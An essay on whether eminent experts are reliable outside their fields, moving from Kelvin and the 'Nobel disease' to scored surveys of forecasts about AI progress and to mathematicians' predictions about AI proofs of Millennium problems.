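Lord Kelvin, one of the leading physicists of the nineteenth century, estimated the age of the Earth from the way it loses heat. In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, a paper from 1862, he assumed that the planet had started out uniformly hot and had cooled by conduction, like a solid ball of rock. The ground gets warmer with depth, and this increase becomes more gradual as the planet cools. If *T* is the starting temperature above that of the surface, *G* is the increase in temperature per foot of depth today and κ measures how fast heat spreads through rock, then the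 age is

*t* = *T*² / (π κ *G*²)

Kelvin used an initial temperature *T* of 7,000°F, a temperature gradient *G* of one degree per 50 feet near the surface and a thermal diffusivity κ of 400 square feet a year, which give an age for the Earth of about 98 million years. Allowing for uncertainty in these figures, he put the Earth's age between 20 million and 400 million years, and by 1897 he had narrowed this to between 20 million and 40 million. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

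Kelvin's calculation was correct, and few people alive knew more about the conduction of heat, but his assumption about the Earth's interior was wrong. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry pointed out that if heat moved more easily deep inside the planet, for example because hot material could flow, the ground near the surface would stay warm for much longer. The Earth could then be billions of years old. This problem mattered more than Kelvin's ignorance of radioactivity, which many accounts blame but which he couldn't have known about in 1862. Perry's objection required no new discovery. Geologists had also objected that their rocks needed far more time to form. Kelvin's range of 20 million to 400 million years reflected the uncertainty in the numbers he put into the formula, but not the possibility that the formula was the wrong one.

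Luc Montagnier shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for discovering HIV. The following year he reported that bacterial DNA, diluted in water until almost none was left, gave off radio signals. The journal accepted the paper within days, and Montagnier chaired its editorial board. That claim was arguably about physics rather than virology, but in April 2020 he also made one closely related to his prize-winning work, saying that someone had inserted pieces of HIV into the virus that causes COVID-19. Other virologists replied that the matching sequences were so short that they turn up by chance in many organisms.

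### The "Nobel disease"

The Skeptic's Dictionary defines "the Nobel disease" as a tendency of some laureates to embrace "strange or scientifically unsound ideas", usually late in life. Its entry lists 13 of them, including Pauling and Montagnier. The list also includes Brian Josephson, a physicist who came to believe in psychic phenomena, and Kary Mullis, a chemist who denied that HIV causes AIDS.

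In a 2020 article in *Skeptical Inquirer*, the psychologists Candice Basterfield, Scott Lilienfeld and their colleagues used such cases to argue that intelligence does not protect people from irrational beliefs. They suggested that some laureates come to feel they know everything, or fail to notice biases in themselves that they would see in others. Years of praise may encourage both. They treated the cases as proof that a great scientist can also be seriously irrational, which one genuine case is enough to show. They did not claim that laureates are more prone to odd beliefs than other scientists, since nobody has the data to show it.

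Ballantyne's idea of epistemic trespassing offers a different explanation, which does not require a flaw in the expert's personality. Someone who lacks a field's evidence and skills often also lacks the knowledge needed to notice what is missing. Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer: that the other field has no relevant evidence, that one particular piece of evidence settles the question, or that the trespasser's skills carry over. He thinks experts should usually be much less confident when they judge questions outside their own field.

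Pauling could reasonably have offered the third defence, since his chemistry had already solved a medical problem in sickle-cell anaemia. But his cancer work needed a trial designer's skills, such as knowing when to start counting days of survival, and he lacked them. Trespassing therefore explains the cancer error fairly well. It explains his error about colds less well, because his statistical methods were ahead of most doctors' and he went wrong by generalising from skiing children to everyone, and it doesn't explain the triple helix, which was an error within his own field.

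In experiments published in 2015, Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people how much they knew about personal finance and then how familiar they were with 15 financial terms, including three invented ones such as "pre-rated stocks". People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim that they knew the invented terms, even among those who did equally well on a test of financial knowledge. The researchers found similar results in other subjects, including biology, and even when they warned people that some of the terms were fake.

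To find out whether feeling like an expert caused the false claims, the researchers gave some people an easy geography quiz and others a hard one or none. Those who took the easy quiz felt more knowledgeable and were more likely to say they had heard of towns that don't exist. Nothing in the quiz would have made the towns more familiar, so the feeling itself must have had an effect.

These experiments do not directly test trespassing, though they are often cited as evidence about it. The participants were members of the public, not professors or prize-winners, and they overclaimed in subjects they felt they knew rather than in other people's. The results fit Pauling's confidence about DNA at least as well as his confidence about cancer. They also suggest that a prize could lead to overclaiming if it makes people feel more knowledgeable without teaching them anything, but nobody has tested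 this on Nobel laureates.

### The missing denominator

The Skeptic's Dictionary parodies its own diagnosis with an "MD disease" and a list of 41 doctors who hold strange beliefs. Nearly 600 people had won a Nobel Prize in the sciences by 2015, when the page was last updated, so the 13 laureates are about 2% of the total. The United States alone had about 900,000 licensed doctors, so even if all 41 were American, they would be about one in 22,000. On these figures, a laureate is almost 500 times as likely as a doctor to be listed, but a laureate who endorses astrology is also much more likely to be noticed than a family doctor who does.

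The 2% isn't an error rate either. An error rate is the number of false claims divided by the total number of claims, and nobody has counted how many claims laureates make outside their fields. Suppose each of the 13 made one false claim. If 200 laureates had each made five public claims outside their fields, 1.3% of the claims would be false. If only 20 laureates had each made one, 65% would be false. The list would be the same in both cases, because it leaves out laureates who were right about something outside their field, as well as those who knew they weren't qualified and said nothing.

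The entries are not all errors of the same kind. The physicist Lord Rayleigh is listed because he was president of the Society for Psychical Research, but holding that post is not in itself a factual claim. Philipp Lenard, another physicist, is listed for his Nazi ideology, which was much worse than a factual mistake.

Pauling's record outside chemistry includes successes. Besides explaining sickle-cell anaemia, he campaigned against atmospheric nuclear tests because of the danger from fallout. The New York Review of Books endorses a contemporary's judgment that he was essentially right about the danger, though he exaggerated it. People who use the vitamin C story as a warning rarely mention this campaign, and an admirer could just as easily cite the campaign without mentioning vitamin C. Judging his track record would require considering all the checkable claims in his more than 1,000 publications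 and many speeches.

Fame also affects which errors get studied. Collins and Pinch think we would probably never have heard the claim that vitamin C cures cancer if Pauling's name had not been attached to it. His fame helped him persuade the government to pay for two proper trials, and his book led other researchers to test vitamin C against colds. Many doctors have had equally mistaken theories that nobody took seriously enough to disprove.

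The Skeptic's Dictionary concludes that an expert's opinion outside their field has no more authority "than yours or mine". That is a claim about averages, which individual cases can't establish. At least one comparison of averages suggests otherwise. Most of the British experts who forecast COVID-19 better than the public were not epidemiologists, so training in a neighbouring field can evidently help.

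To learn whether laureates are unusually reliable or unreliable, researchers would have to choose a group of them without looking at their opinions, collect all their checkable claims and compare those with claims by less eminent scientists on the same questions. Ioannidis did something similar for medicine when he matched highly cited papers with less-cited ones from the same journals. Like the list of laureates, a list of failed predictions by AI's critics or enthusiasts, however long, can't show how reliable they are unless someone also counts the predictions that came true.

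## Surveys and tournaments: how specialists' forecasts of AI progress turned out

To count specialists' hits as well as their misses, someone has to collect their forecasts in advance and keep all of them. Several groups have done this for AI since 2016, gathering forecasts from hundreds of specialists, mostly about test scores and other measurable milestones a few years away.

Earlier comparisons relied on predictions that people had happened to publish. Armstrong and Sotala compared the dates that experts and non-experts gave for human-level AI. Katja Grace found a spreadsheet mistake in their comparison, but even without it, the comparison would have shown little about accuracy, because two groups can agree on a date and both be wrong.

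### The 2016 survey

Meanwhile, Grace had begun surveying researchers directly. Alexander recounts in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the 2016 survey drew responses from 352 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, about a fifth of those invited. They estimated how many years it would take for each of 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible for AI.

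*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the results, gives two reasons these researchers might do better than Tetlock's political experts. First, although individual breakthroughs are hard to foresee, long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular. Second, averaging many people's forecasts improves accuracy.

Levermore (2023) scored the researchers' median forecasts six and a half years later. The forecasts implied that about nine of the 32 milestones would have happened by then, and Levermore judged that ten had. The Brier score was 0.21 (lower is better). For comparison, Levermore also scored altered versions of the same forecasts. The last row of the table adds the score for giving every milestone the same probability.

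| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The researchers' medians | 0.21 |
| Every milestone 1.5 times further away | 0.27 |
| Every milestone 1.5 times closer | 0.29 |
| The same forecasts shuffled once among the milestones | 0.31 |
| 31% for every milestone | 0.21 |

Ten out of 32 is 31%, so someone who knew how many milestones would happen, but not which, could have tied with the researchers by giving each one a 31% chance. Nobody knew that number in 2016, so getting the overall pace right was an achievement. The researchers were much worse at predicting which milestones would come first. About 70% of their discrimination, the *D* in Tetlock's scoring, comes from one milestone, winning the World Series of Poker, which they gave a 90% chance and which had happened.

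Levermore noted that the scoring was crude because it rounded most probabilities down to the nearest level the researchers had stated. Interpolating linearly between those levels gives a score of 0.22, so the rounding made little difference. Deciding which milestones had been reached is a bigger problem, because Grace had asked when a task would be feasible for a well-funded laboratory that chose to attempt it, and outsiders can see only what laboratories have announced. Levermore was 90% confident only that between 7 and 15 milestones had been reached.

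The researchers also erred in both directions, which the total doesn't show. AI had advanced faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. They were probably also too pessimistic about mathematics. Their median date for AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, was 2051, but AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, in July 2025.

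### The same questions six years later

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and 740 mostly new respondents. Alexander, writing in June 2023, had been very impressed by the first survey but was dismayed by the second. Nine milestones had already happened, all earlier than the median forecast. The researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

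AI had reached some of the milestones before the survey began. An AI called Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, yet the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected that milestone in 2027. Perhaps they assumed that a question about something already achieved must mean something harder. That wouldn't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT met three months after the survey closed, which they had expected to take between four and ten years.

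Alexander's tally of nine early and none late overstates how badly the researchers forecast. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by June 2023. One product also met five of the milestones, so those five misses are closer to one mistake than to five. Even so, if the researchers' 10% dates had been well calibrated, we would expect only about three of the 32 milestones ever to be met before those dates. Within a year, eight already had been.

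A likely reason is that many respondents had no worked-out view and gave a number of years that sounded sensible. Alexander compares this with Platt's Law, the joke that forecasts of human-level AI always put it 30 years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the median milestone moved back three years. It would have moved back six if the researchers had been repeating the same number of years, and would have changed only in response to new information if they had been predicting fixed dates. An answer of "about six years" was roughly correct in 2016 for tasks of middling difficulty, but repeating it produced large errors once those tasks were months away.

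The answers also depended heavily on wording. In 2016 Grace asked some questions in two forms that should have given the same result. Researchers' median answer was 2061 for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for when they would do so in every occupation. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the dates in the latest large survey of this kind were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which were 13 and 48 years earlier than in the survey a year before. A journalist reporting what AI researchers expect can therefore choose between dates nearly 70 years apart.

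### Specialists, superforecasters and the public

Grace's surveys had no comparison group. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, included one in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers.

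Four of these were about AI's scores on well-known tests. MATH has competition problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages. The last was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

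| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Both groups did badly. Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, these probabilities give Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The experts were less wrong, giving each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. But the four results are far from independent, because rapid improvement in language models lies behind all of them, so together they are not much stronger evidence for the experts' view of AI than one question would provide. Multiplying the four ratios would favour that view by about 65 to 1, but this would be valid only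 if the results were independent.

Over all 38 questions, experts answering within their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. The experts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress, the experts more so. The median expert thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster thought $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts forecast that 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would be captured directly from the air and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

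In both fields, the specialists expected more progress from their technology than the generalists did. This made their forecasts more accurate than the generalists' in AI, which advanced quickly, but less accurate in climate technology, which didn't. The AI specialists may have seen something that the superforecasters missed, but the climate results suggest that people who work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it, and that in AI this optimism happened to be right. The evidence, four related AI questions and a few on climate, is too limited to show which explanation is correct.

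In an earlier contest, by contrast, professional forecasters did better than AI experts. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had professional forecasters predict AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and he later ran a follow-up for 2023. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters underestimated progress both times, and AI experts underestimated it even more. So neither specialists nor skilled generalists have been consistently better at forecasting AI.

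Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, which would rank around the bottom 3%. This is the clearest advantage for specialists in any study of AI forecasting, but as with Tetlock's undergraduates, ignorance alone can't explain the gap. Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat a rule that predicts no change, or one that extends the current trend, so a member of the public who answered "no change" throughout would have done at least as well as a typical expert.

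The two rules, "no change" and "the trend continues", did well because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. On the AI tests, though, "no change" would have failed completely. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is weak evidence that it beat "no change" but not that it beat the trend.

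The organisers also hoped to learn whose views on human extinction deserve more trust, so they compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero. Neither pessimism nor optimism about extinction therefore suggests that someone forecasts the next few years badly, and a good short-run score is no reason to adopt a person's view of the long run. Estimates of remote risks can also change greatly with how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, describes an earlier survey by the institute in which people gave a median 5% chance of extinction by 2100 when asked for a percentage, and one in 15 million when asked for odds alongside examples of other rare events.

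### A standing panel of experts

The institute designed its next project to produce many more forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts who make forecasts about AI every month. They are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Many have excellent credentials. For instance, 41 of the computer scientists are professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. The panel began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years.

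In the panel's forecasts, an expert's profession was a very poor guide to how much AI progress that expert expected. This gives little support to the common assumption that economists doubt AI and employees of AI companies believe in it. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the four professional groups in pairs, question by question, and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. The experts disagreed widely, but mostly with members of their own profession. For example, the most optimistic quarter of experts predicted that drugs discovered by AI would bring in at least 50% of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter predicted at most 10%. Experts were also split on whether AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, some of the hardest in mathematics,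 by 2040. The median expert gave this a 60% chance.

Superforecasters agreed with the experts, within the margin of error, on 69% of forecasts. They predicted less progress than the experts on 26% and more on 4%. The public predicted less progress than the experts on 71%.

The most quoted result from the first wave was misleading. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. But the survey had asked panellists to estimate what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. titotal illustrates the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A panellist who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, should answer 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. Some panellists probably gave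 their own probability for each scenario instead, as one superforecaster admitted doing, so nobody can tell what the 23% measures.

The institute corrected its wording and defended the format, arguing that progress is partly a matter of opinion, so without a vote in 2030 there would be nothing to score. It pointed out that its main findings also rest on other questions, and titotal agreed that the error did not invalidate the rest of the report.

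*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* makes a different criticism, that even the "slow" scenario is ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Offering this as the lowest option might lead panellists to expect more progress. One of the report's authors replied that panellists could choose the scenario as the best match even if they expected less, and that some people thought it had already come true. Whether the critic or the author is right, the answers to this question are weak evidence of what experts believe. The forecasts about test scores don't have this problem.

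### What has happened since the panel began

Most of the panel's forecasts are for 2030 or 2040, so few can be scored yet, but early signs suggest the experts expected too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a survey from November and December 2025 that asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

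That five-year forecast held for only weeks, but the jump was smaller than it looks. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test used only 15 problems. The four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts still underestimated progress, though on a test this small, one more correct answer would have doubled the score of any of the earlier four models.

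By spring 2026 the panel had raised its expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the same people's answers nine months apart, on a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter by 2040. A 7 means AI will be a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and an 8 means it will be a technology of the century, like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average barely changed.

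On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. Asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. All three groups expected AI to reach that success rate on tasks of between three and four hours by the end of 2026. During the survey, with more than seven months of 2026 left, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that a new model had reached three hours and six minutes.

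Superforecasters started out more sceptical and changed their minds faster, much as Tetlock's foxes did after failed forecasts. Willingness to change one's mind may be a better thing to look for in a speaker than either profession, but the panel has not yet shown that the people who changed their forecasts most are the most accurate.

The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. It reports a median expert forecast of 2050, but that date assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and an even chance only several years later.

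Good Judgment, a forecasting company that works with superforecasters, has objected to another of the institute's summaries. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the institute's blog post made superforecasters sound more optimistic about AI's forecasting skill than the full report did. The company has a commercial interest in the question, but readers can check its complaint against the report.

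### Forecasts for a single year

People did better when they looked only one year ahead. In a survey the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts with what happened. The starting values below are the latest that any forecaster could have seen, though some answered before the newest scores came out.

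| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
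| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for two of the five tests were almost exactly right. The forecasters predicted about three quarters of the actual improvement on OSWorld, a little over half on Cybench, and nearly twice the actual improvement on SWE-Bench Verified. Overall, the forecasts were much more accurate than those in the 2022 tournament. Forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting three, and by 2025 forecasters had recently seen how quickly scores could rise.

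The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the tests. They expected about half the revenue that the three companies reached. This was partly because the starting figure was outdated, but the companies' revenue also grew by a factor of 4.8 in a year, well above the two or three that many forecasters had assumed. They also expected public concern to rise far more than it did. Their median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose, giving a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

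Most of these forecasters were not eminent. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected human-level AI after 2030 were just as accurate as those who expected it sooner. The group's good results therefore did not depend on the members who expected the fastest progress, whose forecasts tend to look more accurate in a year when AI advances quickly.

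Epoch AI mentions that Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third, and that Peter Wildeford, who regularly places well in forecasting contests, came 14th. Their results are weak evidence that practice at forecasting AI carries over to new questions, because Epoch AI picked these two names from a list of 421 and would have had less reason to mention well-known forecasters who finished in the middle.

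These projects provide almost no evidence on whether the most eminent specialists forecast better than the others, as Marcus assumed when he appealed to Sutton. Grace's surveys and the tournament treat each group of experts as a whole. The panel has enough distinguished professors to test the question once more of its forecasts come due. Mostly junior forecasters produced good median forecasts, which suggests that eminence isn't necessary for predicting next year's test scores. It could still help, but no eminent group answered the same questions, so there is no comparison to show whether it does.

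### When specialists expected too much

In recent results, specialists have mostly underestimated AI progress, but they have also overestimated it. According to Levermore, four milestones that researchers surveyed in 2016 had given at least a 50% chance of happening by early 2023 still hadn't happened: beating the best players of *StarCraft* and of *Angry Birds*, learning Atari games from 20 minutes of play, and folding laundry as well as a person. The worst miss was *Angry Birds*, which the researchers had been 90% sure AI would win by 2022. In the 2022 survey, researchers again expected it to be the milestone reached first.

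These failures don't fit well with the idea that specialists simply underrate AI. Three are games that laboratories may have had little reason to keep working on once language models became more valuable. A forecast of what a laboratory *could* do is hard to check if nobody tries. Laundry is different, because a robot that folded it well would be worth a lot of money. Folding it requires handling soft objects in the physical world, and robotics is one of the areas where the researchers had expected faster progress.

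Driverless cars will test whether specialists still expect too much of machines in the physical world. They made 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The panel's median expert expects 20% by the end of 2030, the public 12% and superforecasters 8%. To reach the experts' figure, the share must double every year for six years, while the superforecasters' figure requires growth of about 75% a year. Unlike higher scores on programming tests, this growth also requires factories, permits and willing passengers. If the share ends up near 8%, the experts will have overestimated progress, as they did with hydrogen and carbon capture. If it passes 20%, superforecasters will have underestimated AI again, and by more than the public did.

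## Mathematicians' statements about AI in mathematics, compared with events

Whether an AI has proved a theorem is easier to settle than whether a robot folds laundry as well as a person, because a computer can check every step of a proof. Mathematicians also know better than anyone how hard their open problems are, so if credentials help people predict what AI will do, they should help here. But these predictions also require knowing how fast AI is improving, which is outside mathematicians' field.

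### Checking a proof by computer

The Riemann hypothesis implies that the number of primes below *x* differs from a standard estimate by at most roughly √*x* × log *x*. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof. Nobody had written an ordinary paper to go with it.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks, which volunteers finished within a day. The formal statement of the hypothesis comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two comparison tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Several independent proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept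 a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which also found no errors.

These checks show that the hypothesis is true, but not why. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof in ordinary mathematical language, and its 265-page draft still rests on 13 assumptions that it doesn't prove. Such checks also can't show how much of the work a human did, so "AI won't help to prove this by 2030" is easier to score than "AI won't prove this alone".

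### What AI proved in 2026

By July 2026, AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether they can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite. OpenAI proved that they can, and *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that the company wrote out the whole result in Lean.

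Four weeks later OpenAI released results on 372 more open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. At least three of the results were as important as work that wins a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded on roughly 9%. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days and repaired 14 others, though repairs are normal in research at this level.

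The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. This count and OpenAI's success rate both take unsolved problems into account, which makes them better evidence than a list of successes.

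### Statements by individual mathematicians

Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, wrote in 2023 that he expected the AI of 2026, used properly, to be a "trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research. His forecast has turned out well. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's account of the proof, which describes something very like co-authorship. Alpöge had the idea of combining two arguments that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The "trustworthy" part of Tao's forecast is more doubtful, given the three proofs that OpenAI withdrew.

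Tao was too cautious the following year. In November 2024 Epoch AI released its FrontierMath test and asked several leading mathematicians to comment on sample problems. Tao expected the problems to "resist AIs for several years at least". Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, thought getting even one of them right was well beyond the AI of the time. By early 2025 a model had scored 24% on the test. The problems vary in difficulty, so this score doesn't prove the model had solved the ones Tao and Gowers saw. But as a forecast about the whole set, "several years" was wrong within months. Tao had the Fields Medal when he made both forecasts, so a listener could not have used it to decide which one to believe.

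The president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said in June 2025 that "we're very far away" from AI having anything serious to say about the Millennium problems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on the forecasts of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, quotes the remark. It may have been correct about the AI of June 2025, but it is also a forecast. Although the forecast has no date, 15 months is too short to count as "very far away" in any ordinary sense. The institute sets the problems and judges the solutions, so few people were better placed than its president to say how hard they were, but the position gave no special knowledge of how quickly AI would improve.

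A sound claim about AI's capabilities can also soon go out of date. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interviewer asked Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, to describe the hardest problem AI could solve. Litt answered that nearly every leading model had won gold at the last Mathematical Olympiad, and that this was a good baseline for what to expect. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof came just over a year after that Olympiad.

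Mathematicians were better at predicting which Millennium problem would be solved next than at predicting when. Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations*, published in the first half of 2026, reports that they had recently begun to name Navier-Stokes, though experts had earlier told the journalist it was centuries out of reach. The computer scientists in Grace's 2016 survey did the opposite, predicting the overall pace of AI well but the order of the milestones badly. However, the mathematicians' answers come from a journalist's conversations over coffee, and nobody recorded how many named other problems.

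Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came closest on timing. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, and might do so within a year or a year and a half. Later reports identified it as Navier-Stokes. The longer estimate ended in July 2026, about two months before a rival company produced the proof. Hassabis's Nobel Prize was in chemistry, and his knowledge of his own laboratory's work was more useful here than the prize. He also had a commercial reason to sound optimistic.

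DeepMind's work also shows how a specialist's careful statement about one method can turn into a careless one about AI. Its system, which had little in common with a language model, had found signs of a blowup in a frictionless fluid swirling around a central axis. In February 2026 Vlad Vicol and two other mathematicians proved that almost any blowup with that symmetry would disappear once friction was added. Vicol said that making the method work "would really require a miracle", and Frank Merle, who won a major prize that year for related work, agreed that it did not work as it stood. Both were talking only about that method, but Scientific American suggested that the AI revolution might be "nowhere near" solving the problem, and that a solution might need a feeling for fluids that no current AI could have. OpenAI's proof, published a few months later, refutes the magazine's suggestion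 but not what Vicol and Merle said.

### The panel's forecast and the two-year rule

These quotations are a small and unrepresentative sample, because journalists and companies chose whom to ask. In the panel, which kept everyone's answers, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one. They answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

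Experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, and so did the different kinds of expert. For 2030, the medians were 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters. Individual experts disagreed much more than the groups did. A quarter of them gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. On this question, a listener would have learned almost nothing from knowing which of the three groups a forecast came from. Mathematicians were not one of the panel's professional groups, so the results don't show how they would have answered.

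Scoring the forecasts is harder than checking the proofs, because the forecast question depended on the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* lists three conditions for the Clay institute to consider a problem solved. A suitable outlet must have published the solution, at least two years must have passed since then, and mathematicians worldwide must generally accept it. The panel's question also required five specialists to agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI.

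For a "yes" by the end of 2027, someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025, less than four months after the survey closed. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster interviewed in the article, noticed this and gave 2% for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, well above the median. Hassabis's statement influenced his forecast most, so he had to decide how seriously to take a company's chief executive.

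Mayland's figures and the panel's can be compared with what history alone would suggest. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* finds that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that about half of them remain unproved a century after someone proposes them. The Millennium problems fit this fairly well, since one out of seven solved in 25 years implies a half-life of about 112 years. If each of the six remaining problems had a half-life of 100 years and they were independent, the chance that someone would solve at least one within *n* years would be

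1 − 2^(−6*n*/100)

The table applies this formula to the period from the end of the survey to the last date a solution could appear in print and still count.

| Deadline (end of year) | Solution published by end of | Historical rate, with or without AI | Median expert | Mayland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2025 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 2030 | 2028 | 13% | 20% | 40% |
| 2040 | 2038 | 42% | 60% | 80% |

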